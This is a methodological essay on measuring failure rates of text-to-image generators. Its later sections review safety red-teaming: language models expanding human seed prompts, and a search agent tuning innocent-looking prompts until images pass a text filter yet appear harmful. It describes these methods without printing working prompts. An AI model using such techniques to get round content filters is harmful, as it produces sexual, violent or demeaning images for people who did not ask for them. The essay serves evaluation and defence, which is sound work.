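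One way to measure repetition in a set of prompts is to count how many different pairs of words begin them. Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* and found that ECHO, their collection of prompts from social media, had 2.3 times as many as earlier benchmarks. This is a quick check for editing instructions, which often start with a verb, but noun-pair prompts can all start with "a photo of" and still be about very different things.

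For noun pairs, it is more useful to count the things themselves. If p_i is the share of pairs that use container i, the effective number of containers is

1 / (p_1² + p_2² + …)

The effective number of containers equals the actual number if all containers appear equally often, and is lower otherwise. The 30 drink pairs that GPT-3.5 wrote in one reply use 21 containers, with an effective number of about 17. Even this overstates the variety, because a wine carafe and a wine decanter count as unrelated containers.

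Repetition can also make a failure rate look more precise than it is. If a test has n prompts in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, it is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent prompts. For 180 prompts in groups of 15, a correlation of 0.2 would reduce this to 47.

Zhao and colleagues' twelve blended patterns have this layout, but their results show no sign of the problem. The number of failures per pattern has a variance of 2.5, while chance alone would produce about 2.9. This is a rough check with only twelve patterns, but it suggests that the 74% is a fairly precise average for patterns of that kind. The 74% still doesn't cover kinds of failure that neither GPT-3.5 nor the researchers thought of.

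A simulation in *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that more testing may not compensate for clustered prompts. In the reference condition, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings of generators rose from 0.88 after 1,500 rounds to 0.95 after 3,000. In a stress condition with clustered prompts, it was 0.61 after 1,500 rounds and 0.60 after 3,000. The stress condition may differ in other ways too, so clustering may not explain the whole gap.

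An evaluator should therefore report the number of patterns as well as the number of prompts, and give a failure rate for each pattern. Weighting every pattern equally in the average would also prevent a pattern with many prompts from dominating the result.

### How test sets age

Zhao and colleagues repeated the tea cup test in July 2024, nine months after the original experiment, and newer generators still did badly with a simple prompt. But they retested only one pair and produced a few sample pictures, without reporting a success rate.

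Nobody seems to have published a similar retest with the leading generators of late 2026. The closest evidence is from Lei and colleagues, who tested ten open generators on 113 pairs from the same dataset and found scores between 0.80 and 0.90. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) describes current generators as increasingly reliable at drawing what a prompt states, but much weaker at drawing what it only implies. "A tea cup of iced coke" states everything the picture needs, so the best current products can probably draw it, but it would take a new test to find out how often they succeed.

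The judge can become outdated as well. GenEval, a 2023 benchmark of simple prompts, uses an automatic evaluator from that time. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that this evaluator had marked wrong and judged 190 (84%) correct. *EPIC* did not use these verdicts to change the scores, and an audit of rejected pictures doesn't measure how many wrong pictures the evaluator accepted. Still, the result suggests that much of a strong generator's remaining failure rate on GenEval may come from the evaluator's mistakes.

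Small differences between top scores are hard to interpret. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) lists GenEval scores of 0.89 for GPT-Image-2 and 0.87 for Qwen-Image, but presents them for reference only, on the grounds that the benchmark departs substantially from human preference.

A published failure rate should come with the date and the exact versions of the generator and the judge. An evaluator can test a new generator on a random sample of the old pairs, including some that earlier generators drew correctly. Testing it only on the old failures would bring back the selection problem, since some of them would improve by luck.

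### When another model rewrites the prompt

Many commercial image products have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it. For example, the language model might expand "iced cola in a teacup" into a description of a white china cup with a handle, full of dark fizzy liquid and ice. If the picture is correct, the product has passed the test, but the image model may still draw a glass when given the original prompt.

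Abdulrahman and colleagues measured the effect on three open generators, with Qwen3-VL-32B as the rewriter. The figures are the percentage of requirements that the pictures met, as judged by a vision-language model.

| Generator | Stated content, plain prompt | Stated content, rewritten | Implied content, plain prompt | Implied content, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 69.3 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 50.8 |
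| FLUX.2-klein | 85.3 | 87.6 | 47.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 76.9 | 86.2 | 42.0 | 61.6 |

Rewriting helped most when the prompt left something to infer, such as the bare branches of a cherry tree in winter. It helped less with prompts that only needed more detail. On one benchmark of composition, it hardly changed the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (41.2 before, 40.9 after). Composition is the category closest to noun pairs, so rewriting may not fix every failure on noun pairs.

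The failure rate also depends on the quality of the rewriter. When a smaller version of the same model did the rewriting, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gained only 66% as much on implied content. Two products with the same image model could therefore have different failure rates, and one product's rate could change if the company replaced its rewriter.

Rewriting may also become harder to detect. Abdulrahman and colleagues trained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to imitate the effect of a rewritten prompt. This raised the score on implied content from 37.7 to 43.0 and left evaluators no rewritten text to inspect or rewriting step to turn off.

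With an open generator, an evaluator can run each prompt with and without the rewriter and report both results. With a commercial product, the evaluator can only save the rewritten prompt, if the product reveals it, and describe the result as the failure rate of the whole product. In both cases the judge should compare the picture with the original prompt. If the rewriter changes the tea cup to a glass, a picture of a glass matches the rewritten prompt but not what the user wanted.

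### Prompts from real use and prompts that change

Ge and colleagues built ECHO to keep a benchmark close to how people currently use image generators. They collected posts on X about the image generator in GPT-4o, followed the replies to recover missing context, and used language models to extract more than 31,000 prompts. After manual checks, they made a test of 848 prompts for new pictures and 710 for edits to existing ones. The tasks include translating the label on a product and drawing a receipt with a given total, which older benchmarks did not cover.

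ECHO's prompts reflect real use better than invented noun pairs do, but they aren't a random sample of it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that fashions affect the topics, with an unusually large number of requests for the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio, and that people post successes more often than failures. This second bias is the opposite of the one created by selecting pairs that Midjourney failed to draw. Many prompts are in ECHO because GPT-4o handled them well, which probably helped GPT-4o finish first on the editing tasks.

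ECHO's automatic judges also agree poorly with people. When five people ranked the outputs of eight systems for 200 prompts, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.117 with GPT-4o's, 0.083 with Gemini 2.0's and 0.045 with Qwen2.5-VL's, where 1 is perfect agreement. The people agreed only moderately with each other (0.49 on a different scale, from 0 to 1), partly because the prompts are open-ended and the outputs differ in style as well as accuracy. Without human ratings, a small difference between two systems on ECHO is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

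DynT2I-Eval deals with ageing by continually generating new prompts. Wang and colleagues split 14,845 long picture descriptions into parts such as subject, setting and lighting. A program draws a new combination of parts, and a language model turns it into a prompt with a checklist for the judge. About a trillion combinations are possible, so memorising the test is impractical, but they all reuse parts from the same descriptions.

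To show why new prompts matter, the researchers generated four sets of 500 prompts and tried 26 configurations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the first. The configuration that scored best there had an average rank of 22.0 on the other three sets according to one judge and 19.3 according to another, both worse than the 13.5 expected from a random pick. For FLUX.2-klein-4B, the configuration chosen in the same way still ranked between third and sixth of 24, but it scored barely better than the default settings. The best of many scores is partly luck, as zero failures in 20 can be, and fresh prompts are needed to reveal this.

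Because the prompts keep changing, DynT2I-Eval compares two generators on the same new prompts and then updates each one's rating, as chess federations do for players. In 150 comparisons of how well pictures followed their prompts, the judge's choice matched a person's 85% of the time. In the resulting ranking of twelve generators, Stable Diffusion XL came last for following prompts but second for attractiveness.

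Such a ranking does not give a failure rate. If every generator became twice as likely to draw coke in a tea cup, their ratings might not change. ECHO has the same limitation, since it reports how often one system beats another. To track a failure rate over time, an evaluator could keep one fixed set of pairs for comparison with earlier years and add a new set from the same patterns at each test. If a generator improves on the fixed set but not on the new one, its developers have probably tuned it to the published pairs.

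## Machine-written prompts in safety red-teaming

Safety red-teamers often look for innocent-looking prompts that produce nudity, gore or demeaning stereotypes nobody requested. Researchers call these prompts "implicitly adversarial". The failure is nearly the opposite of drawing coke in a glass, where the generator leaves out something the prompt asked for. Ordinary users can come across implicitly adversarial prompts by accident, and a filter that checks only the wording may not block them.

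Such failures are rare in the leading products, but people use those products heavily. OpenAI counts more than 3 billion images a week, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026). If one in a million were harmful, that would be more than 3,000 a week. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need to check about 3 million randomly chosen images from real use and find none harmful. Red-teamers instead pick prompts that seem likely to fail, so their success rate depends on which prompts they pick, just as the failure yield for noun pairs depends on which pairs are chosen.

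The judge's mistakes also matter more when harmful images are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 images are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 244 images, 199 of them harmless. A judge that catches 10% and wrongly flags none will flag five images, and someone could easily take that low count as proof of safety.

### Safety classifiers as judges

In automated red-teaming, the judge is usually a safety classifier, a program that decides whether an image is harmful. Many classifiers cover only one kind of harm. NudeNet detects nudity and Stable Diffusion's built-in checker flags sexual content, as *InGuard* (2026) points out, so neither is built to judge gore. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) describes a detector that identified pornography very well but violence poorly. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), three classifiers agreed with human labels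 on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the same 400 images.

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges' verdicts with human labels on images from commercial products. The table gives the results for nudity. "Correct alarms" is the percentage of flagged images that people also considered explicit violations, and "found" is the percentage of all such violations that the judge flagged.

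| Judge | DALL-E 3, correct alarms | DALL-E 3, found | Nano Banana 2, correct alarms | Nano Banana 2, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67 | 8 | 17 | 5 |
| InternVL2 | 35 | 79 | 29 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed criteria | 67 | 70 | 56 | 91 |

NudeNet missed almost all violations. InternVL2, a general vision-language model, found most of them, but about two-thirds of its alarms were false. Gemini did better, though not well enough to be used alone, and people confirmed the successes in the main results. People agreed less about hate and suicide than about nudity.

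A poor judge can make a red-teaming method look far more successful than it is. Kharlapenko and colleagues reran three earlier methods, which had success rates of 100%, 73% and 52% according to their own judges. With Gemini as the judge, the rates were 0%, 6.7% and 0.3%. The last drop is somewhat exaggerated because the 52% is a share of prompts and the 0.3% is a share of images. The 33 prompts produced three harmful images, so up to 9% of the prompts may have worked.

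### From 1,000 human prompts to 27,650

*From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to generate new prompts from 1,000 human-written ones, called seeds. The seeds came from a public competition run for *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers typed prompts, looked at up to 12 images for each, and submitted any that they considered harmful. Four rounds produced 3,748 different prompts, and *From Seed to Harvest* took 250 from each of four categories (sexual, violent, hateful and biased).

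They also sorted the volunteers' approaches into seven strategies, some as ordinary as naming a different country or group of people. For each seed and strategy, four language models wrote five new prompts each. A program grouped these 20 by meaning and kept four dissimilar ones. That should have given 28 prompts per seed, or 28,000 in all, but the models refused some requests, which left 27,650. DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion then each drew one image per prompt, more than 138,000 in total.

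For comparison, the researchers had the language models write prompts from a seed alone and from a strategy alone. The middle columns show the percentage of images that each classifier flagged. The Q16 classifier detects inappropriate content in general.

| Prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion checker | Q16 | Different places named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human seeds | 41.1 | 15.4 | 18.4 | 58 |
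| Machine, seed only | 40.0 | 3.0 | 16.7 | 186 |
| Machine, strategy only | 51.4 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 130 |
| Machine, seed and strategy | 30.8 | 36.3 | 11.7 | 535 |

Quaye and colleagues call the success rates of the first and last sets comparable. The averages over the three classifiers are close (25.0% and 26.3%), but only because one classifier's rate more than doubled while the other two fell. NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion checker are both meant to detect sexual content, yet their rates moved in opposite directions. In the last set, the checker flagged images from the bias prompts (40.7%) slightly more often than images from the sexual ones (39.6%). It may be responding to something other than the intended harm, but the study reports no human labels for the new images to test this.

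The comparison is also biased against the machine prompts. Volunteers picked the images in the human set because they looked harmful, while the machine set includes every image its prompts produced. If each image had a 5% chance of being harmful, a volunteer with 12 to choose from would find at least one harmful image 46% of the time. The machine prompts may therefore work better than the table suggests.

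Their clearest gain is in variety. The last column counts names of places, and also of nationalities and religious or political groups. The researchers measured how evenly the prompts use these names with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of all such mentions that use name i. H rose from 5.28 for the human seeds to 7.48 for the full machine set, equivalent to going from about 39 equally common names to about 179. Some of this increase is because the machine set has almost 28 times as many prompts. One of the seven strategies is also explicitly to request new places. The seed-only set is a better comparison because it also has 1,000 prompts, and it still includes three times as many places as the human set.

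However, naming a place in a prompt does not add local knowledge. In the competition's first round, an estimated 57.5% of participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa. A language model can move their ideas to Nairobi without including anything that a person from Nairobi would have noticed. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that the new prompts may repeat the seeds' biases and rely on stereotypes.

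The machine-written set also lost some of what made the seeds valuable. A person had seen each seed produce a harmful image, which is not true of the new prompts. The language models refused mostly on particularly sensitive seeds, so the gaps are probably where a red-teamer would most want coverage. The researchers evaluated the images and the variety of the prompts, but not whether the new prompts still look innocent.

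### A search agent with separate judgements

*From Seed to Harvest* finished its prompts before giving them to any image generator. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the generated images to guide the search for prompts. A language model writes a prompt, the target generator makes an image from it, and a judge model scores the prompt and the image separately. The combined score is highest when the image looks harmful and the prompt does not. The language model receives the scores and tries again.

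The researchers started from 30 harmless prompts in each of 11 categories and ran 20 rounds, with three images per prompt. An attempt succeeded if the prompt passed OpenAI's text filter and the scoring judge flagged at least one image. Three people also examined a sample of prompts and images. These are the success rates on the open generator FLUX.1-schnell.

| Judge | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
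| Gemma 3 4B | 58.7 |
| LLaVA Guard | 49.6 |
| Google SafeSearch | 1.2 |
| At least one of three people | 37.0 |
| Majority of three people | 11.0 |
| All three people | 2.0 |

The first figure is probably too high, because Gemma also guided the search and the agent may have learned what Gemma flags. SafeSearch covers mainly adult content and violence, so it would miss many of the 11 categories even if it made no mistakes. The human figures count single images and also depend on people judging the prompt innocent. If 11% of images were harmful and the three images for each prompt were independent, about 30% of prompts would produce at least one harmful image, which is still only half of Gemma's figure.

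The comparison between methods is more reliable. By majority vote, Ma and colleagues' method beat three earlier ones on all four open generators, and on FLUX its rate was twice the runner-up's. But a judge that errs differently on different systems can distort comparisons too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two equally harmful systems score 60% and 46%, although the judge is 80% accurate on both.

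Extra attempts also raise the success rate, as they do in stress tests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older text model 50 times, without disguising them, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

### How instructions shape what testers find

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how testers are instructed, another choice that could affect the count. It reviews 228 past exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions simply asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. Some never explained what counts as harmful. The review does not show whether these differences changed the results, because the exercises also differed in their testers, targets and time limits.

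The researchers tested that with simulations. A language model rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail, to make 45 versions. The same model then followed these versions to attack five text models, which produced 20,812 usable results.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't. When they named a very specific harm instead of a broad one, the rate was lower for physical harm (12.5% versus 14.6%) but higher for psychological harm (22.7% versus 20.7%). In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target (1.31).

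The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, so the results for those two factors are experimental. The examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, which could easily differ in other ways that matter. The simulations also involved no human testers or image generators. They give image red-teamers a good reason to publish their instructions, but no estimate of how much those instructions affect image red-teaming results.

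### Many prompts, one weakness

If a generator turns a certain hospital scene into an indecent picture, it may do so whichever country the prompt names. Ten such seed prompts with 28 variants each would produce 280 harmful prompts but reveal at most ten weaknesses. A red-teamer should therefore report both the number of seeds and the number of prompts that led to a confirmed harmful image.

Human collections can be repetitive too. One participant supplied about 37% of the submissions in the competition's first round, and the organisers analysed only a random sample of that person's work.

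Near-duplicates are still useful for checking a fix because they show whether the developer has removed a weakness or only blocked one wording. In June 2026, the security company Mindgard showed the BBC an innocent-looking instruction that led ChatGPT to produce gruesome and sexualised images. Slightly altered versions still gave disturbing results, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

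### When a test finds nothing

Two months earlier, OpenAI had published results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The outcome was safe 99.1% of the time in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. Mindgard's discovery is consistent with these figures, which apply only to the tested prompts, but it shows why they don't prove the model is safe.

The two totals also combine different violation and miss rates. In standard mode, 22.0% of the images violated policy, and the filters missed 3.9% of those. In thinking mode, only 6.7% violated policy, but the filters missed 12.5% of them. If other prompts made thinking mode produce violations as often as standard mode, and the filters still missed 12.5%, the unsafe share would rise from 0.8% to about 2.8%. A model also classified the images, so any violations it overlooked counted as safe.

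OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that the two Images 2.5 models showed unsafe images for 1.09% and 1.41% of adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. Neither difference is statistically significant. Both new models scored 0.00% for extremism, but the percentages reported for that category are consistent with a sample of only 39 prompts. With no failures in 39 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 7.4%. That limit applies only to prompts like the ones tested, and a larger sample of the same kind would not reveal dangers the testers hadn't thought of. OpenAI cautions that the results apply to a fixed test set and that some samples are less precise than others.

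Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be worthwhile without measuring anything, because it can prove that a weakness exists. One harmful image is enough to prove this. A test that finds no harmful images is evidence of safety only to the extent that its prompts were varied and its judge would have noticed a harmful image.

### What automation saves

Quaye and colleagues expanded their seeds in about 12 hours of computing, whereas the competition had taken months. A red-teamer can run the same prompts on every new version of a product, which would be hard to ask of volunteers. Machines can also take over much of the reviewing of disturbing images.

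Automation can't take over all of the work, because people have to check the classifier. The competition's professional raters spent just over five minutes on each example. At that pace, one person would need about 11,500 hours to check the 138,000 images in *From Seed to Harvest*. Checking a random sample is more realistic, but the sample has to include images the classifier passed, or the checkers won't see the harms it missed. Feffer and colleagues automated both the attacks and the judging, and still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results. The competition's organisers gave the checking to trained raters with access to support, because they thought it unethical to require volunteers to do it.

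The evidence for automation is strongest for testing for a known weakness in new settings and repeating old tests. The evidence that it finds new kinds of weakness is weaker, since people supplied both the seeds and the strategies in *From Seed to Harvest*. However, Ma and colleagues' search began with machine-written prompts, and people confirmed some of the harmful images it found, so human examples are helpful but not necessary.

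### Publishing prompts that work

Developers can use a list of working prompts to repair a product, but the list can also help other people make harmful images. Projects differ in how much of their lists they publish.

| Project | Shared or promised | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Quaye and colleagues, *Adversarial Nibbler* | The competition's prompts with safety ratings | Detailed results from private classifiers |
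| Quaye and colleagues, *From Seed to Harvest* | Code and human seeds | The new prompts |
| Ma and colleagues | Code | Prompts and harmful images |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | Code and judging criteria for three kinds of harm | Prompts, strategies, unsafe images, and criteria for hate and suicide |
| Feffer and colleagues | Raw attacks, on request, for researchers and affected developers | Public access to the raw attacks |

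Withholding the prompts but releasing the code offers only partial protection, because a determined person could produce a similar set. It also prevents outsiders from checking how many prompts are near-duplicates or how many images the classifier misjudged.

Publishing the prompts in full also has lasting effects. The developer of an online product can block them, and Kharlapenko and colleagues report that human-written seeds often stop working after such fixes. After that, finding that few of the published prompts work is weak evidence about other prompts. Nobody can update the copies of an open generator that people have already downloaded, so the prompts may keep working on those copies indefinitely. Telling affected developers first and giving vetted researchers access on request, as Feffer and colleagues plan to do, avoids most of these problems. The public report can still include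 the number of distinct seeds that worked and the judge's error rates, neither of which would help anyone make a harmful image.
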